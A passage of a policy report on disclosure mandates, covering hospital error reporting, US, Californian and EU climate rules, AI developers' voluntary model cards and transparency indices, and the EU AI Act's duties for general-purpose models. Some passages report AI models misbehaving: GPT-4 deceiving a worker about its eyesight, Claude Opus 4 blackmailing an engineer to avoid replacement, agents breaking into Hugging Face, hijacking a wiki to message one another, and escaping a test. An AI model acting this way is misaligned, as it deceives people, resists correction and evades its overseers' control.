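Minnesota adopted the stronger policy in 2003, requiring hospitals to report certain serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, and publishing the number at each hospital. The first annual report listed 99 events. Four years later the count exceeded 300, partly because the state had widened its definitions. Publicity evidently did not stop hospitals from reporting, but the figures cannot show how many events they left out.

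Confidentiality has not produced full reporting either. The health department's inspector general had doctors review the records of hospitalised Medicare patients (most of them over 65) from October 2008, and found that the hospitals' internal systems had missed 86 percent of the injuries the doctors identified. In most of those cases, staff had not considered the event reportable, a problem that neither confidentiality nor the threat of publicity would fix. The same office found that 27 percent of such patients were harmed by their care in 2008 and 25 percent in 2018. The 2005 act took practical effect between those dates. Without a comparison group, the figures cannot isolate the act's effect, but they make a large effect unlikely.

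In 1999 the supporters of mandatory reporting had a shocking estimate of deaths from medical errors, heavy news coverage, a detailed proposal from a respected body, the president's backing and working models in about a third of the states. But they had no culprit, because the deaths were spread over thousands of hospitals and the report attributed them more to badly designed systems than to careless people. They also lacked an organised group that would use the data every day, as investment funds use company accounts. Their opponents were doctors and hospitals, whom the public trusted and who could offer an alternative that sounded safer. Mandatory reporting was refused only at the national level, and by 2008 about half the states required hospitals to report serious events, though many of them kept the hospitals' names confidential.

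### Climate risk

Climate disclosure got further, since a federal regulator adopted a mandate, though it later withdrew its support. In 2010 the SEC issued guidance explaining that its existing rules could require a listed company to discuss climate change. For example, a company had to describe the main risks to its business, which might include flooding. The guidance created no new duty, and each company judged whether the subject was material to its investors.

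The commission proposed detailed rules in March 2022 and received more than 24,000 comments, according to the Associated Press (2026). On 6 March 2024 it voted three to two, along party lines, to adopt a narrower version that dropped the most disputed item, "Scope 3" emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers. Larger companies would have had to report emissions from their own operations (Scope 1) and from generating the energy they buy (Scope 2), but only where these were material. Most listed companies would also have had to describe their material climate risks and report severe-weather losses above a set amount.

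Nine legal challenges followed, and the courts combined them into one case. *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule* (Dewey, 2026) recounts that Republican state attorneys general and industry groups argued that the SEC had exceeded its powers, while environmental groups complained that the rule did too little for investors. On 4 April 2024, 29 days after adopting the rule, the SEC suspended it until the courts had ruled, and no company ever had to comply with it.

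After Donald Trump returned to office, the commission had a Republican majority. In March 2025 it voted to stop defending the rule. In July, however, it told the court that it did not plan to reconsider the rule and asked the judges to decide the case. The judges declined in September. They put the case on hold until the commission either defended the rule or reconsidered it through the formal process, according to the SEC's timeline in *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). On 29 May 2026 the commission, by then three Republicans and no Democrats, proposed to rescind the whole rule. Comments closed on 3 August. Chemnick (2026) reported in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* that managers of public pension funds were among those who objected.

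The legal dispute is over how to read a phrase Congress wrote in 1933. Congress listed 32 items that a company selling securities must disclose, and let the SEC require "such other information" as the public interest or the protection of investors called for. In its proposal, the SEC reads this as permission to add only items of the same kind, about a company's business or finances. To support reading such powers in context, it cites the Supreme Court's 2000 ruling against the FDA on tobacco, among other authorities. Dewey argues that the phrase is open-ended, and that the SEC has for decades added requirements with no direct equivalent on the list, including environmental risks in the 1970s. The SEC's narrow reading would also put at risk other rules not closely tied to financial information. Dewey thinks the SEC is trying to bind future commissions by limiting its own authority.

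The other main argument for rescission was cost. The SEC estimates that rescission would save companies about $4.9 billion a year over ten years. It argues that requiring disclosure only of material emissions would not reduce costs much, because a company may have to calculate its emissions before it can tell whether they are material. Dewey objects that the SEC estimated the savings but not what investors would lose. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release*, adds that disclosure rules should avoid "the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". Admirers of the toxic release inventory praised it for changing what companies did, an effect that Atkins treats as a fault.

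The SEC also expects companies to keep supplying climate information to investors who ask for it. Of the 5,391 companies that its staff could match to a commercial database, 23 percent disclosed Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions for 2023, as did 55 percent of the largest filers. A year earlier, only 1 percent of small and newly listed companies had done so. A report cited in the proposal found rates above 90 percent among S&P 500 companies in 2024. This disclosure is not negligible, but it is far from complete unraveling, and the 2024 rule had documented that voluntary reports were hard to compare. The SEC does not really dispute the gap, but it thinks investors with a special interest in climate should pay to fill it so that other shareholders do not have to.

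Organised investors wanted the climate disclosure mandate, many companies already reported voluntarily, common reporting standards existed and the regulator was willing. But no single event had exposed companies hiding climate risks from their shareholders, and Congress had never voted for the rule. Three commissioners adopted it, so an election was enough to undo it. The securities acts and the law behind the toxic release inventory are statutes, which a new administration can enforce weakly but cannot repeal without Congress.

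California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023 that apply to companies doing business in the state, whether or not they are listed. The International Sleep Products Association's *California Finalizes Climate Reporting Regulations* (2026), a summary for mattress makers, sets out who must report. SB 253 requires companies with revenues above $1 billion to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 emissions from 2027, which is more than the SEC asked for. SB 261 requires companies with revenues above $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years.

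The US Chamber of Commerce sued, arguing that the laws compel speech in breach of the First Amendment. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked enforcement of SB 261 during the appeal but let SB 253 proceed, according to King & Spalding's *California Extends SB 253 Greenhouse Gas Reporting Deadline*. The first SB 261 reports had been due on 1 January 2026. Mondaq's *CARB Finalizes Initial Rulemaking Package for SB 253 and SB 261* reports that companies posted more than 120 of them on the state's public docket, although the state could no longer require them. Dewey puts the number of companies within California's disclosure requirements at about 5,000, so most companies covered by SB 261 probably did not report, unless they published elsewhere. The state also postponed the first emissions reports under SB 253 from 10 August to 10 November 2026 while it revised its rules, according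 to Davis Polk's *CARB defers initial SB 253 reporting deadline*.

The European Union also had a statute, which it later narrowed. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 would have required about 50,000 companies to report in detail on climate and other environmental and social matters. By 2025 European governments were more worried about falling behind American and Chinese industry, and companies complained about the paperwork. Amendments adopted in February 2026 limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, and delayed it for many of those. The SEC cites the European retreat in support of its own. But the EU kept a mandate for its largest companies, and Dewey considers what remains stricter in many respects than the American rule that never took effect.

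## What AI developers disclosed voluntarily, 2019 to 2026

The reports that AI developers publish voluntarily are hard to compare, as are companies' voluntary climate reports. Developers began publishing them as a research custom and later promised governments they would continue, but some have disclosed less as their models have become more valuable.

### From model cards to the GPT-4 report

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a model card. Besides test results, the card would state what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, listed error rates by age and sex.

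Developers widely adopted model cards but never agreed on what they should contain. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It found 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information alone.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the sources of its training data. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, omitted both, along with the hardware, the amount of computation and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. It did publish a long system card on the model's risks, which described a test in which GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

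### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House, and eight more companies joined them in September. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) includes a promise to have staff and outside experts test new models for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The companies also promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases", according to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that promotes regional innovation. The reports would cover each model's capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and effects on fairness and bias.

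The promises applied only to models more powerful than those already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

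Outsiders could not check some of the promises. The companies had agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that, of the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing by then about how they protected their weights. These companies may still have kept the promise, which did not require them to describe the protection.

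At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below the level it had called intolerable. Companies could withhold details if publishing them would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

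Twelve developers published frameworks after the summit, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that one original signatory, the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none in July 2026. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached set danger levels. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

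A company can also revise its framework without clearly saying what changed. Zhu compared successive versions and checked whether each developer's own account of the revision identified every important change. In 64 percent of cases, the account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. Even when a mention of the general subject was enough to count, 30 percent of the changes went unmentioned. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less likely to announce these than changes that strengthened one. An AI model did the first round of classification and only the author checked it, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

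Anthropic has avoided this problem in recent revisions by publishing marked-up copies that show every change. Zhu traced only one of these revisions in full. Its marked-up copy showed all five important changes, two of which would have been unclear from the written summaries alone.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 to measure how much developers disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model. For each of 100 indicators, the index records whether a company discloses a particular fact, such as the wages it pays people who prepare training data. In the first two editions, 32 indicators covered the data, labour and computation used to build a model. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 35 covered its distribution and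 use.

The researchers choose which developers to score and assess one flagship model from each. In 2023 the team searched for public information itself. Since 2024 it has asked companies to submit a report that covers every indicator, and in 2025 it compiled reports for six important companies that had not submitted one. Two researchers separately give each answer one point or none, and settle disagreements by discussion. The company then sees its draft scores and can contest them or gain points by disclosing something new. The team then publishes the scores and the reports.

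The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from information that companies first published through the index process. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that these new disclosures covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company and added 14.2 points to the average score. From 2023 to 2024, the score of the Israeli developer AI21 Labs rose by 50 points, while OpenAI's rose by one.

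The fall in 2025 also doesn't compare like with like. The researchers made many indicators stricter and replaced others, so that 55 of the 100 were new and only nine were unchanged. They also scored four companies for the first time, all with low scores: xAI and Midjourney received 14 points each, Alibaba 26 and DeepSeek 32. The nine companies scored in both years fell by about six points on average, from 55 to 49, while the overall average fell by 17.

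Six companies have appeared in every edition. The table gives their scores, taken from the figures in Wan and colleagues, and their average.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

All six companies' scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, though the 2025 average was still higher than the 2023 average. Meta and OpenAI went from the top of this group to the bottom. Small changes mean little, given the new indicators. Anthropic's score may also have been lower because it did not write its own report in 2025, and companies that write their own can include facts they have never published.

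Individual answers are better evidence that disclosure declined. In 2024 AI21 Labs stated how much data it had trained its model on, and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither did so in 2025. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how staff and automated systems caught users who broke its rules, but the card for its later model o3 said much less about this. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

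A different set of questions can produce a very different ranking. Mamirov and colleagues scored documentation with an automated system that gave 45 percent of the weight to safety tests and critical risks. xAI was among the best-documented developers, at about 80 percent, although the model assessed was newer than the one that scored 14 on the index.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until April. It told TechCrunch that the March version was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that British lawmakers scrutinized the delay, pointing to Google's public commitments. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report, although it had published detailed ones for earlier Llama models.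 xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. The White House promises gave this explanation some support, since they covered only models more powerful than those already available. Google's explanation depended on whether an experimental version counts as a public release. Both companies were interpreting their own promises, and no regulator or court could overrule them.

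A delay of a few weeks in reporting matters more for AI models than for annual accounts, because people begin using a new model on the day of its release and a rival may overtake it within months. A late report can still help researchers, but not early customers deciding whether the model is safe to use.

### Two reviews in 2026

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed what 13 organisations had published about the effects of their models after release. The Partnership is a non-profit whose founders include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The report found that the public had more information than ever about how people use AI and how AI might affect jobs, but still did not know how often harms and serious incidents occurred. It judged that the leading organisations had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and misuse, and the rest limited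 progress. It also warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information privately to governments and other recipients instead of to the public.

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators of safety. A panel of seven experts assigned the grades, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. For information sharing, the panel gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and every other company a D+ or lower. Every company's grade for information sharing was at least as high as its overall grade. The panel judged the companies' plans for controlling very powerful systems more harshly than their information sharing.

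The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several members of its panel share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises developers who release their model weights, because customers can add their own safety controls, and argued that openly available models allow independent scrutiny. Outsiders can test a model if its weights are published, but they cannot learn from the weights which tests the developer ran or what data it used. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released the weights of their flagship models but scored only 26 to 32 on the 2025 transparency index.

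Some of what developers published in 2026 was not voluntary. Several expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, so their later reports are weaker evidence of what they would disclose without a law.

### What companies gain and lose by disclosing

The 2025 transparency index suggests that developers are most willing to publish what helps them sell. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results showing what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. All 13 published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court, and a log of changes to the model, which makes it easier for customers to keep using it.

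The kind of customer matters too. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the risk and may have staff who can read a technical report. IBM, which scored 95, advertises its openness about training data and safety.

Wan and colleagues conclude from such large differences that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company values it. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business. But IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, far less than a frontier model, so IBM probably had fewer secrets worth protecting. The companies thought to use the most computation were also the least open about it. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each scored at most three of the 34 points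 for information about data, computation and other inputs. The economic theory of costly disclosure predicts this pattern when the most advanced companies have the most to lose.

Copyright gives developers another reason not to disclose their training data. Many have trained models on books, articles and images without permission, and a list of sources would help the copyright owners sue. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Of the 13 companies, only IBM disclosed the sources of the data it had licensed, although the press had widely reported other developers' licensing deals.

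Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, scored 31 to 46 points, in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, public rankings can discourage the most important developers from disclosing almost nothing without making them much more open.

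### The case for discretion

Developers argue that some facts would help competitors or criminals more than the public. Google says that the exact amount of training computation, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help others reconstruct its methods. It also says that someone who knew its data sources could plant harmful material in them. Anthropic gave a more general reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary.

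*Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, supports describing child-safety measures in model cards because writing the card gives developers a chance to check their safeguards. But it notes that these descriptions can also help offenders find models without safeguards.

These arguments are better reasons for withholding particular details than for staying silent on a whole subject. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their model weights. Wan and colleagues think a general description of this kind reduces security little, if at all.

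Training computation is a harder case because outsiders could learn a good deal from a single figure about how quickly the technology is advancing, but rivals could use it too. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted the company to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the public deserved to know what was going on. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, replied that their companies could start by publishing how much computation they had used to train each model, a figure they already had.

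### What voluntary reports achieved

Some developers have published information that makes their own products look bad. In May 2025 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that, in a fictional scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to stop him from replacing it. The next month the company ran similar tests on other developers' models and found that several behaved in the same way. Because Anthropic had tested for the behaviour and published the result, a reader who compared only the companies' own system cards might have wrongly concluded that Claude was unusually dangerous. In 2026 several developers also disclosed break-ins by their AI agents.

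The transparency index led companies to disclose facts they had never published. During the 2024 edition, AI21 Labs produced its first model card for the model under review, and the developer Writer disclosed how much computation and energy it had used. The 2025 edition prompted some companies to describe for the first time how they protected model weights. These disclosures depended on researchers who wrote precise questions and spent months pressing for answers, and on companies that chose to reply.

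Voluntary practice also gave lawmakers a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), recognises that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". It also finds that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public, and concludes that reporting should be mandatory and standardised.

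## The European Union's disclosure rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union required AI developers to disclose information before California did, and before AI had caused any large disaster. Negotiators agreed on the main requirements in December 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI Act, which contains these requirements, originally had no rules for general-purpose models.

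### From the first draft to the deal

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated particular uses of AI. For example, a company selling software to screen job applicants would have had to test and document it. A general-purpose model can screen applicants, but it can also write code or answer medical questions, and its developer would have had no duties just for developing it.

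A proposal becomes law only if both the Council, which represents the national governments, and the elected European Parliament agree to it. *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), an opinion article from Open Future, a think tank that promotes open technology, traces how their positions developed. The governments were discussing general-purpose AI during 2022, and on 6 December the Council adopted a position that included some rules for it. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, so it cannot have been the main reason for those rules. Its influence is easier to see in the Parliament's position of June 2023, which went much further. The Parliament wanted developers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks and to register their models in a public database. It also wanted developers of models that generate text or images to publish a summary of the copyrighted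 material used for training.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which Open Future called a contradiction in terms. France and Germany feared that regulation would hold back their promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, against American rivals. Under the three governments' plan, developers would still have written model cards, but would at first have faced no penalties. The three governments and the supporters of binding rules therefore agreed that developers should disclose some information, but disagreed about whether disclosure should be enforceable.

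Binding duties survived partly because the Parliament could refuse to pass the Act without them. Its negotiators said that an approach "based entirely on self-regulation cannot produce safe AI systems". France, Germany and Italy also could not block the Act alone, because a blocking minority in the Council needs at least four countries. Spain, which chaired the Council, had also already proposed a compromise, with basic documentation duties for all foundation models and heavier duties for only a few. Open Future and several open-source groups had suggested something similar in July.

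In the final deal, the heavier duties depended on how much computation a developer had used in training. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above the threshold and the models Mistral had released far below it, so the deal at first placed little burden on the companies that the three governments most wanted to protect. Negotiators were also short of time, because the Parliament faced elections in June 2024 and a failure to agree could have prevented the whole Act from passing. They reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks, all 27 governments approved it in February, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

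The talks were private, so it is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most. But the duties were a small part of a large bill that most governments and parties wanted, much as the American chemical inventory was part of the bill to renew Superfund. A separate bill on general-purpose models might well have failed in 2023, when no disaster had made one urgent.

### What developers must disclose, and to whom

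The Act's basic duties cover every general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. The developer of an open-source model does not have to prepare the documentation for regulators and business customers unless the model is among the most powerful. The table groups the information by recipient, and its last row comes from the Code of Practice, a detailed guide to meeting the Act's duties.

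| Information | Models covered | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the content used for training | All | The public |
| Capabilities, limits and technical requirements | All except most open-source models | Companies that build products on the model |
| Design, training, test results, computation and energy use | All except most open-source models | The AI Office and national regulators, on request |
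| Notice that a model has crossed the computation threshold | Most powerful | The Commission, within two weeks |
| Reports of serious incidents | Most powerful | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
| Safety framework and a risk report on each model | Most powerful | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |

The training summary, the main document that the Act guarantees to the public, is mostly useful to copyright owners. Under the Commission's template, a developer that has collected text from the web must list the top tenth of the sites it used, ranked by the amount of content taken. The summary doesn't cover dangerous abilities or failed safety tests. It also omits the amount of computation, which Ritchie urged OpenAI and Anthropic to publish. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can ask for that figure, but the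 Act doesn't entitle the public to see it.

Companies that build on a model get more information about it than the public does. OpenAI lets them request its documentation through an online form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*. These companies need the information to meet their own legal duties, and they can complain to the AI Office if a developer withholds it.

The extra duties apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the large-scale harms it has in mind, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate allows six operations for each parameter (or model weight) and each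 token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and it has 405 billion parameters:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

This is nearly four times the threshold. A developer may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission may designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

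Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current US state law. However, much of the information disclosed under the rules is visible only to officials.

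### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for the most powerful models take up less than a page, and a company could interpret them in many ways. The Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover documentation, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk.

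Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. A company that signs can cite the Code as evidence that it is meeting its duties, while one that does not must show that it meets them by other adequate means. The codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted would instead have replaced binding duties.

Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, as companies had promised to do at Seoul, and sends the AI Office a report on each new model before releasing it in the EU. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting an incident "without undue delay". A developer must send a first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer must publish summaries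 of its framework and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Mistral was one of the main opponents of binding rules in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

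Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act in at least one provision. Signatories agree to use independent evaluators in many cases, which, as CSIS notes, the Act does not require. Meta is still bound by the Act, and the Commission had warned that companies that didn't sign the Code might receive more requests for information.

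### A year without enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. During the one-year gap, the Commission planned to rely on a panel of independent scientists to warn it about dangerous models (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). It did not appoint the panel's 60 members until June 2026, ten months into the gap (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

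Meanwhile the EU was cutting back its rules for business, including the climate reporting directive, and in July 2026 it also amended the AI Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

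The amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission's original proposal did not change the two articles that contain the main duties. The Commission had defended the delay for high-risk uses by saying that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. Model developers could not make the same argument, because they already had the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

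The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine a company for giving a false or incomplete answer. This matters because, apart from developers' answers, the AI Office has few ways to find out what happened inside a developer.

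The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, and those with the most powerful models had to answer extra safety questions. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the requests covered how developers protect their models, whether they allow outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also pursued developers that had not published a training summary. A year after the duty to publish one began, some companies were apparently still ignoring it, just as many sponsors of clinical trials ignored a duty that nobody enforced.

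In July, just before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed similar intrusions at three organisations. Commission officials said that both companies had told them before the news became public (Foo, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Both accounts could be true if the officials kept what they knew from the Parliament.

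Incident reporting has been patchy since then. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the takeover happened in the spring, and the Commission would not say when it received the report. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay, or whether the AI Office objected. Soares reports that the Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a public library of software.

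Some incidents are hard to fit into the rules because the Code's drafters listed the harms they could foresee. In discussing the Code's deadlines, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that an abandoned wiki full of messages between AI agents is not clearly a security breach or a serious harm.

A more basic dispute is whether the Act applies at all to a model that escapes during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies to a test that was supposed to be sealed off. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. The Commission maintains that the duties of developers of advanced models run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run.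 Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, disagrees. He says it is uncertain whether the Act covers unreleased models, because it is a product law built around placing things on the market. The exemption was meant to protect innovation. In November 2023, the Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties but offered to exclude research and early prototypes.

The AI Office is also small for its task. It had 145 staff in July 2026, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Heavy fines would carry a political risk. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened retaliation.

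In the enforcement steps it has made public so far, the Commission has relied on questioning developers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. With help from the scientific panel, the office asked both companies to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. A request this broad can reveal incidents that a developer did not think it had to report. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish the answers.

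## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers liable for some disasters their models caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. On 29 September 2025, he signed a law that mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage the risk of such disasters. New York and Illinois have since adopted most of its text.

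### The veto of SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* (2024), it would also have covered modified versions on which another company had spent $10 million or more. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to switch such a model off.

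Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the bill's other main duties. Developers had to put safeguards in place before training, hire independent auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation could cost up to 10 percent of what the developer had spent on computation for the model, and a later one up to 30 percent.

OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed California's SB 1047, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Critics called its shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected instead that the bill singled out models by cost and computation, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He did not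 object to acting early, writing that "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur."

These reasons do not fully explain the law Newsom signed in 2025. It still selects models by computation, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It has no shutdown requirement and no liability for disasters, though Newsom never mentioned either provision in his veto message. The industry's opposition to them probably mattered more than the message suggests.

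### The argument for acting before harm

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three experts to advise the state on AI policy. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that past harm is not the only valid evidence of risk, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. They also cite an international scientific review of AI safety, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting may allow irreversible harm.

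Bommasani and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence. If developers must publish their safety practices and report incidents, lawmakers can learn whether stricter rules are needed. They thought the signs of danger were already growing. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and the company reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

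The California Report supports this argument with historical cases. Researchers warned about computer security in the 1970s, but the internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a student's runaway program compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Cigarette makers hid what they knew about cancer, and oil companies told the public that the science of global warming was uncertain while their own scientists forecast it accurately.

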